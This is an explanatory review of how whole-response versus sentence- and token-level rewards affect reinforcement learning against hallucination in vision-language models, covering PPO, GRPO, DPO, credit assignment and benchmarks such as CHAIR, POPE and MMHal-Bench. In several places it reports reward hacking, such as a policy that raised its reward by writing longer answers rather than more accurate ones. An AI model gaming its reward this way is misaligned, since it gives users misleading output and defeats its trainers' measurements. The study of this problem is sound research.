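# Fine-grained and whole-response rewards for aligning vision-language models with reinforcement learning

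## What does a reward do when a vision-language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and draft reports on medical scans. The answers sometimes contain statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce them. The model generates a response, a judge gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can give one reward to the whole response, or separate rewards to its sentences, claims or words.

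### From image to text

A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The alignment network can be a single linear layer, as in LLaVA, the open model used in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). LLaVA's encoder turns the image into a grid of number vectors, and the linear layer maps each vector into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then processes the image and the prompt as one sequence.

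The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and everything generated so far. It samples one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model, viewed as this distribution over responses, is called the policy.

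Each new token therefore depends on both the image and the preceding words, and the preceding words can outweigh the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an older generation of captioning models. A model captioned a photograph as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. A separate classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table from the image alone. A language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

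Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vision-language models of 2023, using MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the objects the models hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in the collection. Training data is part of the explanation. LLaVA learned to combine pictures and text from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues, while Sun and colleagues note that more than 100 million examples are available for tuning text-only models. They also point out that whoever writes the example answers doesn't know what the model can make out in the picture, so training the model to imitate those answers teaches it to guess.

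### Three kinds of hallucination

Suppose a photograph shows a wooden kitchen counter along a wall. A red kettle stands on the counter, with a toaster to its right, and there is nothing else. A model generates this caption:

> A wooden counter runs along the wall. A blue kettle stands on it. The toaster is to the left of the kettle. A cup sits next to the toaster.

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024), a method for training on detailed AI feedback, sorts such errors into three kinds. The cup is an object hallucination because the picture has no cup. "Blue" is an attribute hallucination because the kettle is in the picture but is a different colour. "To the left of" is a relation hallucination because both objects are in the picture but the description gets their positions wrong.

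A sentence can mix true and false claims, so researchers often split it into atomic facts, the smallest claims that a judge can check separately. The caption above has ten:

- There is a counter, it is wooden, and it runs along the wall (all true).
- There is a kettle (true), it is blue (false), and it stands on the counter (true).
- There is a toaster (true), and it is to the left of the kettle (false).
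- There is a cup (false), and it is next to the toaster (false, since there is no cup).

Six of the ten are true.

### The training loop

Sun and colleagues' system, LLaVA-RLHF, illustrates the usual training loop. They first collected 10,000 human comparisons, in which crowdworkers looked at two responses to the same image and picked the one with fewer hallucinations. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which replaces the human judge and gives each whole response a single score. In each round of the loop, the policy samples a new response to an image and a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy's weights changes the probabilities of the tokens in that response.

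Nowhere in the loop does anybody supply a corrected caption. The reward only makes tokens that the model has already produced more or less likely next time. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the update, known as the policy gradient, in one line. For a language model it amounts to this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

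$\Delta\theta$ is the change to the model's weights $\theta$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $c_t$ is everything before it, including the image. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that token. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was than a baseline, and it sets the size and sign of the step. A positive advantage on "blue" makes that token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

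Without the baseline, training would use the raw rewards. If every caption scored between 0.5 and 0.9, this would make all of them more likely, including the bad ones.

Training improves whatever the reward measures, because the equation has no term for truth. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption resembles human reference captions. Three of the five hallucinated more afterwards. In the worst case, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The researchers hypothesised that CIDEr penalises a wrong object too lightly.

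### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and in how they keep the updates small.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, estimates the advantage with a value function, a second learned model that takes a partial response and predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage is roughly the reward received from that point on minus that prediction.

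PPO also limits each update by clipping. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10. Once updates have raised the probability to 0.12, the ratio is 1.2, and a further rise earns nothing until the policy generates new samples. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result 1, training without any such limit averaged −0.39, and clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82.

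Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the token probabilities of the model being trained move away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the model raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

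The value function is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, notes that it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value function has to be accurate at every token. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward measured against the group:

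$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the kettle caption earns a reward of 0.6, its share of true claims, and three other samples for the same photograph earn 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the kettle caption gets an advantage of about +1.4. GRPO assigns this advantage to every token in the caption, so "wooden" becomes more likely, as do "blue", "left" and "cup". *VeriGate* (2026), which adds step-level checks to GRPO, describes the same limitation for chains of reasoning, where every step of a response receives the same advantage.

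*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than PPO because it uses the group of responses as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the training objective instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces this loop with training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* offers indirect evidence that this matters. It tested a simpler method that trains only on correct answers, and late in training, samples from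 the current model worked clearly better than samples from the starting model. Standard DPO also works at the level of the whole response, since one preference label covers every sentence in the pair, true or false.

### One caption under three levels of reward

A whole-response reward is one score for the complete response. Papers also call it a sequence-level, holistic or outcome reward. A segment-level reward scores each part of the response separately, where a part can be a sentence, a sub-sentence or one answer among several. A token-level reward scores each token. The example below scores the kettle caption in all three ways. The score for the whole caption and for each sentence is the share of its claims that are true, and the token-level reward is a simple penalty for each wrong word.

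| Sentence | True claims | Whole-response reward | Segment-level reward | Token-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wooden counter runs along the wall. | 3 of 3 | none yet | 1.00 | 0 throughout |
| A blue kettle stands on it. | 2 of 3 | none yet | 0.67 | −1 on "blue" |
| The toaster is to the left of the kettle. | 1 of 2 | none yet | 0.50 | −1 on "left" |
| A cup sits next to the toaster. | 0 of 2 | 0.60 for the whole caption | 0.00 | −1 on "cup" |

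The whole-response reward is sparse because it arrives only once, at the end. Many of the papers that propose finer rewards argue that this slows learning. The other two rewards are dense because they arrive at several points along the way, but finer scores are harder to assign. A token-level judge has to identify which word is wrong, and there is not always a single right answer. In the third sentence, the error could be "left" or the order in which the caption names the toaster and the kettle.

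### Judging and credit are separate choices

How finely a judge examines a response is a separate choice from how finely training distributes the result over the tokens, which researchers call credit assignment. The two are easy to confuse because a paper that changes one often changes the other.

The kettle caption's score of 0.6 came from ten separate checks, so the judging was fine-grained. But GRPO still turned that score into a single advantage and applied it equally to the true and false words.

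Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, set up a comparison that changes only the credit. In one of their tasks the model describes several pictures in a single response, and a program scores each description separately. Their baseline averages the scores into one reward and copies the resulting advantage to every token. Their own method keeps the scores apart. It compares the description of picture $s$ in response $g$ with the descriptions of the same picture in the other sampled responses,

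$$\hat{A}_{g,s} = \frac{r_{g,s} - \mathrm{mean}_s}{\mathrm{std}_s}$$

and gives the result only to the tokens of that description. The judging is identical in both arms.

Some methods fall between whole-response and token-level rewards. Jing and Du score each sub-sentence and place the penalty at its last token, then train with PPO. Which tokens the penalty affects depends on PPO's settings. With the settings Sun and colleagues chose, a token's advantage is the sum of all rewards from that token onward, minus the value function's prediction. A penalty at the end of the second sentence therefore counts against the first sentence as well, but not against the third or fourth. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-level version of GRPO in which each token similarly receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Such credit is more specific than a single score for the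 whole response, but a sentence's credit still depends on the scores of later sentences.

A single score at the end of a response can still give its tokens different credit. PPO's value function makes a new prediction at every token, so the advantages vary along the response. How well they pick out the false words depends on how good the predictions are.

### How researchers measure hallucination

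Precision is the share of a response's statements that are true, and recall is the share of what is in the picture that the response mentions. A measure based only on precision favours short answers, since the caption "There is a toaster" contains no errors if the picture shows a toaster, even if it omits everything else.

**CHAIR**, from Rohrbach and colleagues, compares the objects in a caption with those known to be in the image. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Lower is better for both. The original version covers only MSCOCO's 80 categories, which include toasters and cups but not kettles or counters. The kettle caption would therefore get a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 1/2, and its errors in colour and position would not count.

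CHAIR measures only precision, and length affects it strongly. When Li and colleagues asked for a brief description instead of a short caption, LLaVA's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose from 32.7 to 62.7. InstructBLIP, another model, scored 3.4 on the second prompt, with captions about a twelfth as long as LLaVA's. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the measure. Some papers, such as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), also report recall, so that a model cannot improve simply by leaving things out.

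**POPE**, from Li and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions instead of using captions. A question might be whether there is a chair in the image. Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about absent ones. POPE chooses the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture. The last rule gives the "adversarial" questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses all three rules.

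Caption length cannot affect POPE scores, but a model's tendency to answer "yes" can. One model in the original tests correctly identified every object that was present, but its accuracy was 50.03%, which is what answering "yes" every time produces. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was still 66.68. Sun and colleagues add that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes contradict its own detailed descriptions.

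**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions about images, in eight types that include counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. GPT-4 rates each response from 0 to 6 and marks whether it contains a hallucination, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. The rating gives some weight to informativeness as well as precision, but an uninformative response without hallucination gets a 3, which is more than any response with a hallucination can get. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score high. The average rating can also rise without a fall in the hallucination rate. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller LLaVA-RLHF model's average rating from 1.76 to 2.05, while its hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68.

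**FaithScore**, which Jing and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a response into atomic facts and uses a model to check each one against the image. The score is the share of facts that pass. It covers attributes and relations as well as objects, but it too measures only precision.

**BERTScore** measures how similar a response is to a reference text, without using the image. A language model represents each token as a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then matches each token of the response with the most similar token of the reference, and each token of the reference with the most similar token of the response. The F1 version, which Kim and colleagues use as a reward, combines both directions, so a response that omits much of the reference loses points. BERTScore is a weak test of truth. For example, "a blue kettle" scores fairly high against "a red kettle" because the phrases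 are similar.

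## Why does one score for a whole response teach so little?

A single score can rank one caption above another, but it does not show where the errors are in either. This can badly misdirect even a single update, as in this example with four captions of the kettle photograph. Each caption has a sentence about the counter, one about the kettle and one about the toaster, and a judge correctly marks each sentence 1 if true and 0 if false. The trainer can either average the three marks into one reward per caption, as ordinary GRPO requires, or compare each sentence's mark with those of the sentences on the same subject in the other captions.

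| Caption | Counter | Kettle | Toaster | Average | GRPO advantage, all tokens | Advantage within the toaster sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.41 | −0.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | +1.73 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The averages have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so caption A gets an advantage of +1.41. GRPO applies this advantage to every token in A, so even the false sentence about the toaster becomes more likely. Caption C contains the only true toaster sentence of the four, but its advantage is zero, so the update does not reinforce that sentence.

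The marks for the toaster sentence are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Now A's false sentence gets −0.58 and C's true one gets +1.73. The judging is the same in both cases, and only the way credit is assigned differs.

### The size of the misplaced credit

Kim and colleagues turn this example into a general result. They call the difference between the two advantages the credit misattribution. For sentence $s$ of response $g$ it is

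$$\eta_{g,s} = \hat{A}_g - \hat{A}_{g,s}$$

For the toaster sentence it comes to +1.99 in caption A, +0.58 in B, −1.73 in C and −0.84 in D. Normalisation gives both advantages a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average square follows in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_{g,s}^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_g) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_{g,s}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A}_g, \hat{A}_{g,s}) = 2(1-\kappa_s)$$

Here $\kappa_s$ is the correlation between the two advantages. If they always agree, $\kappa_s$ is 1 and there is no misattribution. In the example, the mean squared misattribution is 0.59 for the counter sentence ($\kappa_s = 0.71$), 0.37 for the kettle sentence ($\kappa_s = 0.82$) and 2 for the toaster sentence ($\kappa_s = 0$). It is largest for the toaster sentence because the only true version of that sentence appears in an otherwise false caption.

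The agreement weakens as the number of sentences grows. If $S$ sentences are true or false independently of one another, and their marks have equal variance, then $\kappa_s = 1/\sqrt{S}$. Going from three sentences to ten lowers $\kappa_s$ from 0.58 to 0.32 and raises the mean squared misattribution from 0.85 to 1.37.

To get from the advantage to the update, the trainer multiplies it by the gradients of the sentence's tokens. The misplaced part of the update, which Kim and colleagues call the cross-segment residual, is therefore

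$$\xi_{g,s} = \eta_{g,s}\,\psi_{g,s}, \qquad \psi_{g,s} = \sum_{t \in s} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

and its expected squared size is $\mathbb{E}[\eta_{g,s}^2\,\|\psi_{g,s}\|^2]$. They show that $\mathbb{E}\|\psi_{g,s}\|^2$ is at least the number of tokens in the sentence times the average squared gradient of one token. Their proof assumes that the gradients of tokens in the same segment do not, on average, point against each other.

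For tokens freshly sampled from the policy, this assumption holds automatically. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients cancel:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A token's gradient therefore averages to zero whatever tokens came before it. The cross terms between tokens also average to zero, so the average squared size of the summed gradient grows in exact proportion to length.

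The theorem treats the size of the misattribution and the size of the gradient separately. If the two are uncorrelated across samples, multiplying them gives a residual of $2(1-\kappa_s)$ times a length factor, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are uncorrelated.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single score hurts training most for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning tokens make every segment longer. Their chart-question experiments are consistent with this. But the length factor multiplies both the residual and the correct part of the update, $\hat{A}_{g,s}\,\psi_{g,s}$. A longer segment makes the residual larger, but not relative to the correct part, so length alone can't explain why separate credit would help reasoning models more.

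### Right on average, but noisy

Over many samples, GRPO does not teach falsehoods, although Caption A may suggest that it does. By the identity above, a quantity that does not depend on which token the model picks adds zero on average when multiplied by that token's gradient. This applies to both a baseline and the mark of an unrelated sentence. False toaster sentences will appear in good and bad captions alike, so the effects of the other sentences' marks average out and the effect of the toaster sentence's own mark remains. The plain policy gradient with one score per response is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected total reward, but the marks of unrelated sentences add variance.

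A simple example shows how large that effect is. Suppose a model writes a caption of ten sentences, and in each one it chooses between a true word and a false one, such as "red" or "blue" for the kettle, with equal probability. The model computes the probability of "red" from a raw number called the logit. The logit's gradient is +0.5 when the model picks "red" and −0.5 when it picks "blue".

If the reward is the mark for the kettle sentence alone, minus its average of 0.5, the product is +0.25 every time. If the reward is the total for all ten sentences, minus its average of 5, the product still averages +0.25, but its standard deviation is 0.75. A quarter of the samples make "red" less likely, because a true kettle sentence appeared in a poor caption or a false one in a good caption, and another quarter have no effect. Averaging over eight samples, the group size in Kim and colleagues'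 experiments, only reduces the standard deviation to 0.27, which is still larger than the signal of 0.25.

With $S$ independent sentences, one total score needs roughly $S$ times as many samples as separate scores for the same precision. This doesn't show in the size of GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps them the same size however long the response is. But if the sentences are independent, each sentence's expected update is only $\kappa_s = 1/\sqrt{S}$ times what it would be with its own advantage, or about a third for ten sentences.

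Practical algorithms are only approximately unbiased. Clipping alters some updates, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives different prompts different weights. Separate normalisation similarly gives different weights to sentences within a response. In the four captions, A's true counter sentence gets +1 and C's true toaster sentence gets +1.73 because true toaster sentences were rarer.

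The noise matters more in longer responses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, calls the single advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses. The responses in the survey range from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems. A ten-sentence description of a photograph is at the short end of that range, so a captioning model should still learn from one score, but slowly.

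### What a value function can recover

Suppose PPO has a perfect value function for the four captions, and the judge gives only one score at the end. For simplicity, let that score be the sum of the marks rather than their average, and let the chance that a sentence is true equal how often it is true in the group: one half for the counter and one quarter each for the kettle and the toaster.

Before caption A begins, the expected total is 1. After the true counter sentence it rises to 1.5, and after the true kettle sentence to 2.25. The final total is 2. With the setting that Sun and colleagues chose, a sentence's advantage is the final total minus the prediction just before the sentence:

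- Caption A gets +1 for the counter, +0.5 for the kettle and −0.25 for the toaster, so training discourages the false sentence.
- Caption C gets 0 for the counter, +0.5 for the kettle and +0.75 for the toaster, so its false kettle sentence still benefits from the true one after it.

Sun and colleagues set a parameter called $\lambda$ to 1, which subtracts what was already predictable from earlier sentences but leaves in the effect of how later sentences happen to turn out. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage is the change in the prediction from one point to the next, with the final total replacing the last prediction. The sentences in caption C then get −0.5, −0.25 and +0.75, which all have the right sign.

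This argument assumes a perfect value function. To lower its prediction at "blue", the value function would have to detect that the kettle is red while the caption is still unfinished, despite being trained only on whole-response scores. In LLaVA-RLHF, the value function started as a copy of the reward model, so it also started out unable to detect whatever the reward model missed. Zhang notes that the quality of such token-level baselines in language models is still debated.

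### A sentence also affects what follows

Giving each sentence its own advantage removes noise, but it also removes information about how a sentence affects the ones after it. A token cannot change earlier sentences, so their marks cancel exactly in the average, but it can change later ones, so their marks may not cancel. Suppose a caption of the kettle photograph says "The toaster is not alone on the counter." This is true, since the kettle is there too, and the sentence earns a full mark. But it makes the model more likely to name another object, and the next sentence may invent a cup. An advantage based only on each sentence's own mark encourages the first sentence and penalizes only the second, even though the first helped cause the error.

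Zhang's definition of credit includes such effects. It compares a sentence with an alternative placed at the same point in the response. The model finishes both versions, and the average difference in total reward is the sentence's credit relative to that alternative. Zhang shows that this estimate is unbiased if both versions restart from the same state and continue under the same policy and judge. It also takes a lot of compute, since every sentence needs extra generations.

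A less demanding option is to credit each sentence with its own score and the scores of all later sentences. This drops only the scores of earlier sentences, which cancel out on average, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. With ten independent sentences, the credit for the first still includes noise from all ten scores, while the credit for the last includes only its own, for an average of 5.5 scores per sentence. Jing and Du's segment rewards work roughly this way under PPO. Similarly, Kim and colleagues write that when the parts of a caption share context, the residual also carries useful information, and they mix the two kinds of advantage instead of discarding one.

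### LLaVA-RLHF and its judge

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues describe as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, had a different problem.

They started in 2023 by improving the model they would later train with reinforcement learning. They used 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations for fine-tuning and held out another 60,000 for the later stages. To the fine-tuning data they added 122,000 yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions built from human annotations.

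The fine-tuned model then wrote the responses that crowdworkers compared. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000. Crowdworkers were instructed to judge honesty first and use helpfulness to break ties. One of the sample comparisons for the crowdworkers shows how much a single label leaves out. Two responses describe a busy street. One wrongly mentions parked vehicles, and the other wrongly says a man is holding an umbrella. The second is better overall, so the whole response is labelled as preferred, including the false detail about the umbrella. In another sample, about a sleeping cat, response 1 is labelled as preferred even though, according to the explanation, response 1 contains the error and response 2 is factual. This may be a misprint, but it could have confused crowdworkers if they saw it.

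The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that it converts the representation of the last token into one number. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 of them have to teach the model everything it learns at this stage about which responses people prefer and why.

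Sun and colleagues started their reward model from the same fine-tuned model whose hallucinations it was supposed to detect, and in preliminary runs it sometimes missed them. They also found that the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

Factually Augmented RLHF gives the reward model text about the image. For most questions, this text is five human-written captions from MSCOCO, and for one set of multiple-choice questions it is three written explanations of the answer. The reward model receives the text both when it trains on the comparisons and when it scores the policy's responses, but the policy never receives it. If a response mentions a cup and none of the captions do, the reward model can lower the score based on that mismatch, even if it can't detect from the pixels whether a cup is there.

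The method also adds rule-based rewards. A correct answer to a question with a known answer earns 2 points, and an incomplete response loses 8. Long responses also lose points, most of all detailed descriptions, which lose 10 points for 224 tokens, but longer answers to complex reasoning questions gain slightly. The method still combines all of these points into one reward for the whole response.

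PPO then ran for about 500 steps on 72,000 prompts. Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation, because the synthetic answers in later turns might already contain hallucinations. They compared the versions using a 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench, in the table below, tests general answer quality by having GPT-4 rate answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4.

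| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench rating | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Standard RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Standard RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Added facts and rule-based rewards | 13 billion parameters | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

A larger reward model improved the answers in general but did not improve the two hallucination measures. The MMHal-Bench rating rises only in the last row, which changes several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the captions and how much from the penalties on length and wrong answers.

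With Sun and colleagues' method, the smaller model's hallucination rate did not fall, and the larger model's rose from 0.55 to 0.57, or two more responses with hallucinations out of 96. These rates don't support their conclusion that the method effectively minimises hallucinated output. The higher ratings must therefore come from more informative answers.

Sun and colleagues also used the improved reward model to filter the fine-tuning data, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of it. Scores on MMHal-Bench and POPE stayed largely unchanged. They suggest this happened because filtering gives the model no negative feedback on its own hallucinations, and because the reward model may still have been too weak.

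### Reward models that don't generalise

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models separately from the policies they train, using three public preference datasets. In POVID, GPT-4V inserts errors into a good answer to produce the rejected one. In RLHF-V, people correct the errors in a model's answer to produce the preferred one. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranks answers from 12 models.

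The table gives the percentage of unseen pairs in which each judge picked the preferred response. Guessing would score 50. All four judges use LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters.

| Judge | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| Reward model trained on POVID and RLHF-V | 97 | 68 | 63 |
| Reward model trained on VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |
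| LLaVA 1.6 itself, prompted to compare | 93 | 82 | 79 |

The reward model trained on POVID is almost perfect on POVID data but does worse than chance on RLHF-V. With the older LLaVA 1.5, a reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the right answer in only 12% of POVID pairs. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that these models learned to recognise edited responses. The edited response is the bad one in POVID and the good one in RLHF-V, so a model that relies on signs of editing in one dataset will pick the wrong answer in the other.

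The last row comes from a different part of the study, where LLaVA serves as a judge without any reward-model training. It picks the right answer in 82% of RLHF-V pairs. LLaVA could apparently already judge these pairs, and training on POVID taught the reward model a shortcut that worked better on POVID.

The researchers then trained policies with these reward models, using PPO and a simpler algorithm, RLOO. RLOO samples several responses per prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each one. With the POVID reward model, the policy's responses collapsed under both algorithms.

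Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable, but it didn't reliably beat DPO. Amirloo and colleagues measured hallucination with a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also receives the image. The starting model scored 2.75, and DPO on POVID scored 3.07. With the reward model, PPO scored 3.09 and RLOO 2.72. PPO matched DPO on this rating, but its descriptions mentioned only 67% of the objects known to be in the pictures, compared with 73% for DPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because DPO learned from POVID preferences and the reward model from VLFeedback.

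PPO beat RLOO, which gives one advantage to the whole response, but the two runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. PPO's lead may therefore not come from its value function assigning credit better. Amirloo and colleagues found no clear winner between the algorithms across all their tests.

A cleaner comparison in the same study changes only the judge. The policy samples new responses during training, a judge picks the better of each pair, and DPO trains the policy on those choices. The policy scored 2.72 on the version of MMHal-Bench with images when the judge was the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6, and 2.94 when it was the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6. Both judges compared whole responses, so the difference comes from the quality of their judgments rather than finer-grained feedback. But the difference is small and measured on 96 questions,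 and POPE scores hardly changed.

Another experiment assigned credit more precisely while keeping one label per response. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected response with a copy of the preferred one into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. If the two responses are identical up to the word "blue", the terms for the earlier words cancel in the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the error and what follows. The MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.00 to 3.33, and the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 83.1 to 86.7. The score on MM-Vet, a broader test of knowledge and visual reasoning, fell from 43.2 to 38.0. The new rejected responses also contained errors designed to look like hallucinations, so better credit is only one possible reason for the gains.

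### Which failures could a denser reward have cured?

If the judge is sound and only the credit assignment is noisy, the reward should rise slowly and truthfulness should rise with it. A consistently wrong judge should let the reward rise without any gain in truthfulness. Amirloo and colleagues found that policies with higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than lower-reward policies that had stayed closer to the starting model. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, standard RLHF made answers longer but did not improve results on MMHal-Bench. Both findings look mostly like problems with the judge.

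A judge's consistent mistakes do more harm than its random ones. If it gives the wrong mark to a random 20% of sentences, a true sentence scores 0.8 on average and a false one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so learning is slower but still favors true sentences. Separate scores would help here, because they remove noise from other sentences. But if the judge always accepts the claim that there is a fork next to a plate, even when the image has no fork, the policy will learn to add forks to its descriptions, and scoring the fork sentence separately will only make it learn this faster.

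Neither study tried a finer-grained reward with the same judge, so the rest of this argument is inference. The invented umbrella is the clearest case for such a reward. The response that mentioned it was preferred only because the other response was worse, and a separate label for the umbrella could have marked it as false.

It is less clear whether scoring each sentence would stop the drift towards long answers. Penalties for false sentences would discourage careless additions. But if the rewards for true sentences are summed, a lenient judge would still give longer answers higher scores, and Sun and colleagues' length penalty would still be needed.

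A denser reward, such as one score per sentence, would probably not have fixed the reward model that missed hallucinations, because the model lacked information about the image. The added captions supplied some, but they can also mislead, because a caption doesn't mention everything in a picture. Amirloo and colleagues found this problem in the original MMHal-Bench, where the text-only grader sometimes marked correct responses as hallucinations because they contained more detail than the reference.

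Scoring whole responses probably didn't cause the collapse under the POVID reward model either, because a sentence-level reward model trained on the same pairs could learn to recognise edited sentences just as the original learned to recognise edited responses.

Judging a response in smaller pieces might still help if it makes the judge's task easier. Checking whether a picture contains a cup is simpler than deciding which of two paragraphs is more accurate, and the judge can't tell from a question about a cup who edited what. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that splitting the judgement into smaller tasks could let weaker models provide a strong training signal.

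## Who can judge the parts of a response, and can their labels be used without reinforcement learning?

Splitting a judgement into smaller tasks only helps if the judge can do those tasks well. For image descriptions, people first did them by marking or correcting the wrong words, and AI models have since taken over much of the work. Many projects used the resulting labels to pick the best of several responses or to train the model with variants of DPO, and did not run reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore better evidence about judging than about how reinforcement learning behaves with finer rewards.

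### People mark the wrong segments

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) describe an early collection of such labels, M-HalDetect, in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. InstructBLIP generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs. Ten annotators divided the 16,000 descriptions into segments, often shorter than a sentence, and marked each segment as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. Analysis means interpretation that nobody can check against the picture, such as a remark about the vibrancy of city life. Annotators could use an "unsure" label as a last resort, and any words they left unmarked counted as accurate.

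The researchers then trained two reward models, one for sentences and one for segments. Each is a copy of InstructBLIP with a new output layer that predicts a label instead of the next token. The model reads the whole description in one pass and predicts a label at the last token of each sentence or segment. Training ignores its predictions at all other tokens.

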